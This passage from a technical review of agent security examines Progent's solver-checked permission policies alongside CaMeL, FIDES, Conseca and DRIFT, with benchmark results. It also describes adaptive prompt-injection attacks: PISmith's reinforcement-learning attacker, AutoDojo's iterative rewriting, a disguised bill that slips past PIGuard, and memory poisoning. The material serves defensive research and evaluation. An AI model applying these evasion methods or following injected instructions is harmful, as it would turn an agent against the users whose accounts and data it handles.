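| P5 | Instead of P4, if the injection misleads the policy-writing model | Everything in P3, plus sending email to the attacker's address | Expansion | The user rejects it |

Suppose the injection misleads the agent but not the model that writes the policy, so P4 is in force. The agent calls the email-sending tool with the attacker's address and the contents of the inbox. No rule in P4 covers that tool, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, as P4 allows.

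If the injection also misleads the policy-writing model into proposing P5, the solver finds that P5 allows an email to the attacker that P3 blocks, so Progent prompts the user for approval. If the user refuses, P3 stays in force and Progent blocks the email.

P2 and P5 both add permissions based on text in an email, and the solver cannot determine which of them the user wants. Progent leaves that decision to whoever approves expansions. Approval may not be needed often, since Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of the updates in their tests were expansions.

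An approved policy can also be wider than necessary. P2 lets the agent send a Slack message to anyone until P3 replaces it. A narrower P2 would have blocked Slack messages until the agent knew the user's Slack name, but the user would then have had to approve a second expansion.

### How the solver compares policies

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, text and other data and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Progent uses a solver called Z3. The earlier version used Z3 only to warn rule writers about overlapping conditions.

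An update from policy P to policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that every call the new policy allows is also one the old policy allows. There are far too many possible calls to compare them individually, so the solver looks for a counterexample. Let a_t(v) be true if P allows tool t with arguments v, and let a′_t(v) be true if P′ does. For each tool, the solver tries to find arguments that satisfy

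a′_t(v) ∧ ¬a_t(v)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If it proves that no tool has such arguments, the update is a narrowing. If it finds some, they describe a call that only the new policy would allow.

Suppose the current policy lets the banking agent pay Ana or Ben up to 100. These are three possible replacements:

| Proposed policy | A newly allowed payment | A payment no longer allowed | Relation to the current policy |
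|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, up to 50 | None | 50 to Ben | Inside it |
| Ana or Ben, up to 200 | 150 to Ana | None | Contains it |
| Ana, up to 200 | 150 to Ana | 50 to Ben | Neither contains the other |

For the first replacement, the solver looks for a recipient r and an amount m that satisfy

r = Ana ∧ m ≤ 50 ∧ ¬( r ∈ {Ana, Ben} ∧ m ≤ 100 )

The first two conditions restrict the payment to Ana and to 50 or less. Every such payment also meets both conditions in the brackets, so the "not" makes the formula false. The formula has no solution, so Progent applies the update.

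For the second replacement, the corresponding formula is

r ∈ {Ana, Ben} ∧ m ≤ 200 ∧ ¬( r ∈ {Ana, Ben} ∧ m ≤ 100 )

Setting r to Ana and m to 150 makes this true, so the update is an expansion.

In the third case, the new policy removes some permissions and adds others. If amounts are whole numbers starting at 1, the current and proposed policies each allow 200 different payments, but the proposed policy includes 100 new ones, the payments to Ana of 101 to 200. Blocking payments to Ben doesn't make larger payments to Ana any safer, so this update also needs approval.

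The solver compares the combined effect of all the rules, so deleting a forbid rule can count as an expansion even if the model adds no allow rule. If the model adds an allow rule that covers only calls the policy already allows, the update passes automatically because it doesn't change the set of allowed calls. Solvers sometimes can't decide a formula in a reasonable time, especially one with complicated text patterns. In that case, the guarantee holds only if the software treats the update as an expansion.

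### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call Progent's guarantee monotonic confinement. Let P₀ be the first policy, and P₁, P₂ and so on the policies that Progent applies after it. If nobody approves an expansion between Pⱼ and a later policy Pₖ, then

A(Pₖ) ⊆ A(Pₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ A(Pⱼ)

The agent's permissions can shrink or stay the same during that time, but they can't grow. If nobody approves an expansion during the task, every call that runs is one that P₀ allowed. This holds even if the attacker controls every tool result and the policy-writing model follows every injected instruction, provided Progent's software works correctly and every tool call passes through it.

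The guarantee limits an attacker's ability to add permissions, but an attacker might still be able to stop the agent's work by getting permissions removed. An attacker could mislead the model into proposing a policy that drops a permission the user's task needs. The solver would classify this as a narrowing, so Progent would apply it automatically, and restoring the permission would then require approval.

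Progent can handle policy approval in several ways. One setting keeps the first policy throughout the task. Another applies updates that narrow the policy and rejects those that expand it, so the agent stays within its first policy but could not post the Slack summary in the email example. In the manual setting, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion and can delete individual rules.

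Progent can also approve every expansion automatically, but the guarantee then offers no protection, because permissions can grow whenever the model proposes it. Shi and colleagues used this setting for most of their experiments to represent a user who makes risky decisions. Those experiments therefore measure how well the model writes policies, without the added protection of a careful approver.

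Researchers who compare Progent with other defenses also have to choose whether to turn on policy updates. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), the software that connects Progent to the AgentDyn benchmark leaves them off by default. This makes it harder for Progent to allow legitimate steps that only become clear partway through AgentDyn's tasks.

### What Progent leaves open

The solver only compares one policy with another, so it can't determine whether either matches the user's needs. If a user asks a banking agent to "pay the usual bills", the model may write a first policy that allows payments to anyone. An attacker can then use that permission without needing the policy to be expanded. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous requests among the situations in which Progent may grant more than the minimum permissions.

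Ordinary test runs don't reveal such excess permissions, because the agent has no reason to use them. *Ajar* (2026) describes a way to measure them in Progent, CaMeL and three other defenses. The researchers give each defense tool calls that the agent didn't make during a normal run and record which ones it would allow.

The first policy also depends on the tool descriptions, which may come from an outside supplier. In the Agent Security Bench tests, where the attacker can add a malicious tool, the model made most of its mistakes because that tool's name and description closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell such tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

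A mistaken approval can also let an attack through. A user may recognize that an email to a stranger has nothing to do with a to-do list, but may not recognize a real supplier's account number. Once the user approves a rule, later calls that fit it run without further approval. Handwritten forbid rules can limit the damage, for example by restricting payments to a list of trusted recipients.

An agent can also do harm with the calls its policy allows. A rule that limits each payment to 100 doesn't limit the number of payments, so ten payments can move 1,000 unless an update withdraws the permission partway through. *CaMeLoT* (2026) makes a similar criticism of CaMeL, which checks its policies one call at a time, making it hard to express requirements that apply to the whole run.

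Another problem is that an allowed call can contain harmful content. In the email example, P4 restricts the recipient of the Slack message but not its text, so an injected email could still make the agent put a false deadline in the summary. A rule about the text would have to distinguish a good summary from a misleading one, which pattern matching can't do. Tools that run arbitrary code are similarly difficult to restrict, because the argument is an entire program and a pattern can only examine its text.

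Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices. They removed two AgentDojo tasks of this kind, in which the attacker tries to make an AI travel agent book a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that a person couldn't detect the change either. This limit is reasonable for a program that controls permissions, but users are still at risk from these attacks.

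Progent can stop the effects of a poisoned memory only if the harm involves a tool call that a rule can recognize. It can block the deletion command that AgentPoison is meant to trigger in the health-records agent. It might also stop MINJA's patient swap on an agent whose lookup tool takes a patient number. The user's question names patient A, so the first policy could restrict lookups to A's number, and Progent would then block a lookup of patient B. But it can't correct a question-answering agent that gives a wrong answer after reading a planted record, because the agent makes no harmful tool call.

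Progent doesn't address false answers in general, which Shi and colleagues leave to defenses that work on the model itself. The current version also doesn't cover agents that control a computer by clicking on the screen, though the researchers suggest that future policies could restrict such agents to certain regions of it.

### CaMeL, FIDES, Conseca and DRIFT

Several other defenses use software outside the agent's model to restrict what the agent can do. They differ mainly in what they check and how they produce their rules.

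| Defense | What it checks | How it produces the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | A model writes a policy and proposes updates, a solver detects expansions, and people can add fixed rules |
| CaMeL | The tool, its arguments and where the data came from | A model plans from the user's request alone, and policies are written as Python functions |
| FIDES | Labels on the data | People assign labels and policies in advance |
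| Conseca | Each proposed action | A model writes a policy from trusted context |
| DRIFT | Actions, according to rules that can change during the task | A model generates the policy |

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind, and its first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. Its planning model receives only the user's request, so nothing in a tool result can change the plan. A special interpreter runs the plan and, as *ToolFence* explains, tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

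These tags can stop some attacks that Progent would miss. Suppose the agent may send a message to a colleague, and an injection leads it to include a private document. Progent's rule on the recipient allows the message, while CaMeL can block it because the colleague isn't among the document's permitted readers. But CaMeL would have difficulty with the to-do list, because a plan based only on the user's request can't include the Slack summary, which appears only in the email. Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL reduces utility and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

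Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and the labels follow the data through the task. The agent can keep an untrusted tool result in a variable without letting the model read it. If a planned step violates a policy, FIDES tries to find another plan or stops. Villa and colleagues note that it isn't clear how often FIDES has to stop, and that people must assign policies to tools by hand.

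Conseca, by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, is closer to Progent because a model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. Villa and colleagues point out that Conseca checks each action separately, so a hijacked agent could split a harmful plan into steps that look harmless. Progent's rules have the same weakness. DRIFT also uses a model to generate rules. One of its authors, Chaowei Xiao, helped develop AgentPoison.

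Shi and colleagues argue that neither Conseca nor DRIFT can guarantee monotonic confinement, because neither uses a deterministic program to verify what the model writes. The lack of a guarantee matters most when the model reads untrusted text before it changes the rules, so it matters less for Conseca, provided that the context from which it writes its policy is trustworthy.

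## How well Progent worked in tests

In their main tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. In the May 2026 revision, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate (ASR) was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. For the AgentDojo result, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically.

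### AgentDojo

The April 2025 version gives a fuller breakdown, based on all 629 AgentDojo pairs. It compares Progent with four defenses that come with the benchmark.

| Defense | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.38% | 53.42% | 41.18% |
| Repeated request | 83.50% | 67.41% | 25.91% |
| Markers | 73.20% | 60.41% | 23.85% |
| Tool filter | 65.98% | 61.69% | 8.43% |
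| Classifier | 37.11% | 18.13% | 7.63% |
| Progent | 76.29% | 61.21% | 2.23% |

When there was no attack, the agent completed three fewer of the 97 user tasks with Progent than without it. Repeating the request gave higher utility but let about a quarter of the attacks through. The classifier ended the run whenever it detected an injection, which also ended the user's task. The tool filter came closest to Progent, but 53 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 14 against Progent.

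The researchers also wrote some rules by hand for these tests. They always allowed read-only tools that the agents often need for gathering information, so the model's policies mainly had to control tools that change something or send something out.

Utility under attack rose overall with Progent, and Shi and colleagues think this is because the agent no longer wastes effort on the attacker's task. The agent completed 58 more pairs in the Workspace suite and 13 more in Travel, but 16 fewer in Banking and six fewer in Slack.

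No defense could reach 100% on this measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of agent benchmarks, points out that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the user's task requires. In one Banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents. This flaw doesn't explain the drop in Banking, because the undefended agent read the same damaged files.

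The drop in successful attacks from 2.2% in the first version to 1.0% in the revision may come from a change in the tests rather than an improvement in Progent. The revision leaves out two attacker's goals about hotel bookings, which removes 40 Travel pairs and leaves 589 pairs in total. Of the 14 successful attacks in April, eight were in Travel. If all eight involved the omitted goals, six successes remain, which is 1.0% of 589. The April results without policy updates fit the same explanation. Nine of those 24 successes were in Travel, and the remaining 15 would be 2.5% of 589, the rate that the revision gives for the first policy alone.

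*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, includes an outside test of Progent's released code on all 629 pairs. The researchers had to adapt the code to their set-up.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, April 2025 | 14 of 629 | 385 of 629 | 74 of 97 |
| Progent, outside test | 24 of 629 | 337 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
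| CaMeL, outside test | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 356 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

The outside test supports the claim that Progent stops nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but Progent's utility was much lower than in the developers' results. Differences in the set-up may account for some of the gap. CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack it completed fewer than half as many tasks as Progent.

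### What the approval settings show

Progent's guarantee limits only unapproved expansions, so it can't explain the 1.0% result on AgentDojo. The revision's results for the other settings show where most of the protection came from.

| Setting | ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Approve every expansion | 1.0% |
| Human review | 0% |

The first policy alone accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points that Progent gained with automatic approval. An injection can't affect this policy, which blocks the calls for most injected tasks because they need a tool or recipient unrelated to the user's request.

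Updates lowered the ASR further even when every expansion was approved. They also narrow the policy, which prevents some attacks. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, based on earlier transactions. The request doesn't include Apple's account number, so the first policy has to allow payments to any account. Once the agent has looked up the number, an update can restrict payments to that account. In the April tests, updates reduced the number of successful attacks in Banking from 14 to four, but increased it in Slack from zero to one.

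With automatic approval, the result also depends on GPT-4o's judgment. It usually didn't propose permissions requested in an injection, but nothing guarantees that it won't.

If Progent rejects every expansion instead, the ASR shouldn't be higher than with the first policy alone, apart from random variation between runs. But this lowers utility on tasks whose steps only become clear along the way. In one example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack for the company website finds that one employee has posted a link to a blog, which the first policy doesn't allow it to open. When there was no attack in the April tests, updating the policy raised the share of Slack tasks the agent completed from 61.9% to 90.5%.

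Human review combines both advantages if the reviewer approves the useful expansions and rejects the harmful ones. Careful review can achieve the 0%, but a user who approves everything out of habit would get no more protection than with the automatic setting.

Only 6% of updates needed approval, but among tasks with several updates, more than 6% would show the user a request. If each update independently had a 6% chance of needing approval, a task with five updates would have a 27% chance of at least one request. The real requests are probably concentrated in tasks like the one with the blog link.

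### Weaker models as policy writers

The risk of automatic approval becomes clear when a weaker model writes the policies. The April version had no approval step, so Progent applied whatever the policy-writing model proposed. In that version, Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent's model and tried six policy writers, with and without updates. Some of the totals below are calculated from the results for the four suites.

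| Policy writer | ASR, first policy only | ASR, with updates | Utility without attack, first policy only | Utility without attack, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 60.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

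All six models wrote initial policies that stopped most attacks. Llama's had the lowest attack success rate, but the agent completed fewer user tasks with them than with GPT-4o's. Updates then made the four weaker models' policies much less secure. With Llama, successful attacks rose from 13 to 122, while the agent completed only three more user tasks.

The researchers suggest that the weaker models used the wrong information in their updates or followed the injected text. They recommend using a model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write policies. The revision's solver would also help by detecting Llama's harmful expansions and requiring approval for them. The guarantee matters most in such cases, which the headline results don't measure.

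Updates also take time. In the April tests, an average task took 4.50 seconds without Progent and 13.25 seconds with it. Writing the first policy took 1.55 seconds and updating it took 7.20, while checking the tool calls took only 0.002. A developer who uses only handwritten rules therefore adds almost no delay. Keeping the first policy throughout avoids most of the delay but gives up tasks like those in Slack.

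### Other agent models and frameworks

In the AgentDojo tests in both versions of the paper, Progent also lowered the attack success rate for agents that were already hard to attack. GPT-4o wrote the policies for the April tests.

| Agent's model | Version of the paper | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | April 2025 | 34.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 7.2% | 1.0% |
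| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2026 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | May 2026 | 4.8% | 0.3% |

On a test of about 600 pairs, 0.5% is three successful attacks and 0.3% is two, so the difference between the last two models is meaningless. The Meta-SecAlign result still shows that the two kinds of defense work together. Progent can block the tool call when the model follows an injection despite its training.

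When there was no attack, Progent didn't change the number of user tasks completed with o3-mini. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share completed fell from 87.6% to 83.5%, a loss of four tasks, all in Workspace.

AgentDojo runs agents in its own software, but developers usually build theirs with other frameworks. Shi and colleagues also integrated Progent with LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In the first version, they estimated that adding Progent to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. Progent may not protect every agent equally well, since rules for a coding agent's commands are harder to write than rules for payments.

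The researchers also applied Progent to AutoGen, a framework in which several agents work together and exchange messages. An injection that one agent reads can reach another through these messages. Progent can still block the resulting tool call if it checks every agent's tools.

### Agent Security Bench

The April tests on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker tries to make the agent use a malicious tool, compared Progent with three defenses from the benchmark. The table gives averages over the five injection wordings tested.

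| Defense | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.10% | 70.35% |
| Markers around the user's request | 71.45% | 73.10% |
| Request repeated after tool results | 69.85% | 67.00% |
| Instruction to ignore other commands | 60.85% | 66.60% |
| Progent, policies written by GPT-4o | 68.55% | 7.35% |
| Progent, handwritten policies | 69.40% | 0% |

Without an attack, utility was 72.50% for the undefended agent and 71.00% with the policies that GPT-4o wrote.

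The wording of the injection made little difference to how well Progent worked. Across the wordings tested, the attack success rate ranged from 66.00% to 75.00% without a defense and from 6.75% to 7.75% with GPT-4o's policies.

Most of Progent's failures came from malicious tools that looked like legitimate ones. Suppose a financial agent has a trusted tool called "check portfolio", and an attacker adds one called "review portfolio". A user who asks for investment advice seems to need both, so a policy writer that has only the request and the tool descriptions may allow both. Restricting the malicious tool's arguments doesn't help, because the tool itself comes from the attacker.

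For the handwritten policies, the researchers allowed only tools that the developer trusted. This reduces the attack success rate to zero by definition, since an attack on this benchmark succeeds only if the agent uses the attacker's tool. The approach is practical for a developer who chooses every tool, but harder for users who install tools from a marketplace, because they may not know which suppliers to trust. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an attacker can misuse a trusted tool, for example by getting the agent to pay the wrong person, so the 0% result doesn't show that the agent would refuse.

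### Blocking AgentPoison's deletion command

The first version of Progent also includes a test against AgentPoison on the health-records agent EHRAgent. The attack plants records meant to make the agent run DeleteDB, a function that deletes a database.

Shi and colleagues wrote the policy for this test by hand. It forbids DeleteDB and other dangerous functions, such as SQLInterpreter, which can run any database command. The policy applies to every request, because ordinary questions about patients don't require these functions. It reduced the ASR to zero, with only a slight loss of utility when there was no attack. The researchers didn't test other defenses because they found none they could apply directly.

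The planted records stay in the agent's memory throughout. When a query contains the trigger, the attack now proceeds as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the planted records as examples.
2. The model imitates them and writes code that calls DeleteDB.
3. Progent finds that the policy forbids DeleteDB and returns a message instead of running it.
4. The agent reads the message and writes new code, which can answer the user's question with permitted functions.

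The false record still misleads the model, but Progent protects the database by blocking the deletion. This also preserves utility, because the deletion would prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

The result isn't directly comparable with AgentPoison's published success rates. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful end to end if the deletion command appeared in the agent's code. With Progent, the model may still write the command, so that success rate could stay high even though nothing is deleted.

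The record stays in memory, so the agent is protected only while the policy is in force. Another agent that uses the same memory without Progent can retrieve the record and carry out the deletion. The check also works only if the agent's code can't delete data except through the functions that Progent controls.

The harmful action in AgentPoison's attack on EHRAgent is unusually easy to block because the agent never needs the function it uses. The driving agent is harder to protect because its attacker wants the car to stop suddenly, which is sometimes the right decision. A rule that always forbids sudden stops would be dangerous. A useful rule would have to check whether something is in the way, using information from a source the attacker can't control.

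### Agents that click, and tools that bypass the check

The agents in all these benchmarks use tools with names and arguments that Progent can check. An agent that controls a computer through its screen may have only a general tool for clicking at a given position. A click at the same coordinates might open a message in one window and confirm a payment in another, so a rule that checks only the coordinates can't distinguish the two actions. Restricting clicks to a region of the screen, as Shi and colleagues suggest, would keep the agent out of other applications but wouldn't separate safe buttons from harmful ones within the permitted window.

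The results also don't apply to built-in tools that bypass Progent's proxy, such as a command line that can delete files. The developer would have to disable such a tool, add a check inside the agent, or run the agent in an isolated environment where it can't reach important files.

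## Attacks adapted to the defenses

Most of the success rates developers report for PromptArmor, DataFilter and Progent come from static attacks, whose text doesn't change in response to the defense. A real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again, as AgentVigil did, raising its success rate against the repeated-request defense from 12% to 74%.

### Why a low success rate for static attacks means little

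Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and many defenses against them looked strong in their developers' tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that many of these defenses only hid the gradients that attack programs followed. The misleading images still existed, and attacks designed around each defense found them.

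Developers then began to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, but their own attacks were often too weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up study that broke thirteen defenses that developers had already tested this way.

With agents, a low attack success rate (ASR) can also have causes other than a good defense, such as a model that already resists the test attack. Without any defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed AgentDojo's standard injection in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any added defense would appear to work. That injection has been public since 2024, and Ma and colleagues think newer models have probably encountered similar texts in training.

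A defense can also lower the attack success rate by deleting text the agent needs. The classifier PIGuard stopped every static attack on five models, but when there was no attack, agents using it completed only 33–47% of user tasks, compared with 63–90% without it. In AgentDojo's Travel suite, agents using PIGuard completed 5–25% of tasks because it removed harmless sentences from hotel reviews and descriptions.

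### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses. Three of the twelve, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and DataSentinel, had Berkeley authors. Sitawarin had worked on StruQ.

The attackers knew which defense they faced and how it worked. Ma and colleagues list what else they could use:

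| Method | Further access |
|---|---|
| Gradient search | The model's weights and gradients |
| Reinforcement learning, and search by a language model | The defense's confidence score, and whether it flagged the text |
| Attacks by human experts | A full description of the environment, and the agent's reasoning and tool calls |

Nasr and colleagues also had ample resources, including thousands of queries and hundreds of human participants, so their study tests whether anyone could break a defense, not whether an ordinary criminal would. The results don't apply to Progent or CaMeL, which restrict the agent's actions, because all twelve defenses in the study work on the model or its input instead. According to *PISmith*, the study's reinforcement-learning attack is hard to reproduce because its details and code haven't been fully disclosed.

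### How PISmith trains an attacker

PISmith is a reinforcement-learning attack from Pennsylvania State University, where several of DataSentinel's developers also work. It trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write injections. The attacker can query the defended model and read its answers but can't see its internals.

The attacking model receives the user's request, the text that will carry the injection, and the attacker's goal. It writes a group of K injections, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Standard GRPO, the training method that PISmith modifies, then gives each injection an advantage

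Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Against a strong defense, nearly every injection fails. If all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one in ten succeeds, r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the successful injection has an advantage of 3 and each failure has −0.33. The nine failures together count as much as the success, although they reveal much less about how to get past the defense. When r̄ is below a threshold τ, PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of a success by

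γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ

With γ_max = 5 and an invented threshold of 0.5, γ is 4.2, which raises the advantage from 3 to 12.6. As successes become more common, γ falls back to 1.

With standard GRPO, the model may also start writing near-copies of the first few injections that work and stop finding new ones. PISmith counters this with a bonus for varied output, which is larger when successes are rare. The bonus applies only when variety drops below a limit, because otherwise the model would start producing gibberish.

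The researchers trained the attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 sets of text tasks, including summarization and code completion. These are the average success rates against Meta-SecAlign-8B:

| Attack | One attempt | At least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Several fixed tricks combined | 7% | – |
| Best search by a language model | 21% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 5% | 13% |
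| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

Removing the extra weight on successes from the modified GRPO lowered the one-attempt rate to 57%, and removing the bonus for variety lowered it to 9%. Training on 300 examples from three datasets raised the rate to 99%.

### PromptArmor, DataFilter and DataSentinel under PISmith

The researchers also attacked seven other defenses, including PromptArmor, DataFilter and DataSentinel. None combined high utility with a low attack success rate. Those that preserved utility, such as PromptArmor, were generally easier to break, while the more resistant ones also blocked a lot of harmless text.

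The model behind the filters in these tests was Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. A successful attack has to get past the filter and then mislead the model, and a larger model might have ignored some of the injections that the filter missed. The results are good evidence that an attacker can learn to evade the filters, but they probably overstate how often attacks would succeed on an agent with a stronger model.

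The same attack also worked on agents that had no added filter. After training on AgentDojo's Workspace suite, PISmith succeeded in 62% of single attempts against GPT-4o-mini on the full benchmark, compared with 23% for the best static attack. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 24% and 2%. Adding tasks from AgentDyn to the training raised PISmith's rate on GPT-5-nano to 52%, so the model was more vulnerable than the first result suggested. The Workspace tasks appeared in both training and testing, which may have raised all the PISmith rates somewhat.

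### How AutoDojo rewrites an injection

AutoDojo gives the attacker much less information. The attacker can place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a hotel review, but doesn't know the user's request or which defense is running. The attacker has read about the general types of defense, and learns from each attempt only whether it succeeded.

1. AutoDojo tests several known injections on the defended agent. It scores each by the share of user tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, counting only tasks that involve reading the text.
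2. A separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best injections and their scores. It suggests why some did better than others and what kind of defense may be active.
3. Using this diagnosis, the model writes one new injection. It can revise an earlier one, combine two, or try a different style.
4. AutoDojo tests the new injection, adds it to the list and returns to step 2.

After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best injection it has written. If ten user tasks involve reading the text, the six rounds take 60 agent runs, far fewer than the thousands of queries in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

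Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which together have 389 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The first version of their paper covered nine defenses. The revision covers ten, including CaMeL and ROPE, which also restricts where a tool call's arguments may come from. Two of the researchers, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, had helped develop two of the defenses, PIGuard and DRIFT. The table gives the revised results for GPT-4o-mini.

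| Defense | Utility without attack | ASR, static attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Repeated request | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Markers | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
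| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard lost its perfect score after a short search. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file. The static attack put an obvious command in the bill, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo's version looked like an ordinary bill that gave the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard judges each sentence separately, and no sentence read like a command, so it let the bill through and the agent paid it.

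Most of this improvement came from the search. Before AutoDojo rewrote them, injections from two earlier attacks succeeded at most 11.3% of the time against PIGuard and 4.9% against DataFilter.

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack against weak defenses. Its subtler texts are less effective than a blunt command when nothing filters out the command. AutoDojo also has to return a new text even when an old one works better, while a real attacker could use the old one.

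### Progent and DataFilter on five models

In the first version of the study, the static attack on GPT-4o-mini had a low success rate against five defenses: PIGuard, ProtectAI, DataFilter, Progent and DRIFT. AutoDojo raised the rate against all of them except Progent. The revision adds CaMeL and ROPE, and AutoDojo didn't raise the rate against either. It doesn't include PromptArmor.

Results for the other models are less clear-cut. For each defense, the table gives the ASR for the static attack, then for AutoDojo.

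| Model | No defense | DataFilter | Progent | Utility without attack, no defense → Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 12.6% / 33.4% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 4.6% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 77.2% → 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 14.4% / 26.5% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 63.2% → 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 2.3% / 14.7% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 89.5% → 78.9% |
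| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 70.2% → 63.2% |

AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against DataFilter on every model, and on DeepSeek it brought the rate close to that of the undefended agent. Against Progent, the rate rose slightly on three models and fell slightly on two. The largest change with Progent was eight of 389 pairs, and Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

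The test may have made Progent look stronger than it is. To save money, the researchers used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to update Progent's policies during the search, then switched to GPT-4o for the final measurements. The injections were therefore adapted to policies from a different model than the one used in the final test. DRIFT may also look stronger than it is for the same reason.

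On AgentDyn, where tasks are longer and less predictable, Progent reduced utility without an attack from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7%, or one of 60 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded in 12.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 4.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Policy updates are off by default on AgentDyn, and if the researchers left them off, that would explain much of the lost utility. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE kept utility at 43.3% and allowed only 2.9% of AutoDojo's attacks to succeed.

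A developer could retrain a filter on the injections that AutoDojo writes. Ma and colleagues expect this to help against more varied texts, but the attacker can then run the search again on the retrained filter. Developers can also train the model against an adaptive attacker. According to *PISmith*, OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 with an attacking model called GPT-Red, which kept learning as the defending models improved. By OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, but that result doesn't cover instructions hidden in tool results.

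### Why open-ended requests are the most vulnerable

The success of an injection also depends on how much the user leaves to the text that the agent reads. Ma and colleagues divide user tasks into three groups:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to the one in the request. This group also includes questions that only require the agent to read.
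- In a task with open details, the user names the action but leaves some details to outside text, such as paying the bill in a file.
- In a task with an open action, the user asks the agent to do whatever the text requests, such as everything on an online to-do list.

The table shows AutoDojo's success rates for each group with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Open action (24 pairs) | Open details (238 pairs) | Fully specified (127 pairs) |
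|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
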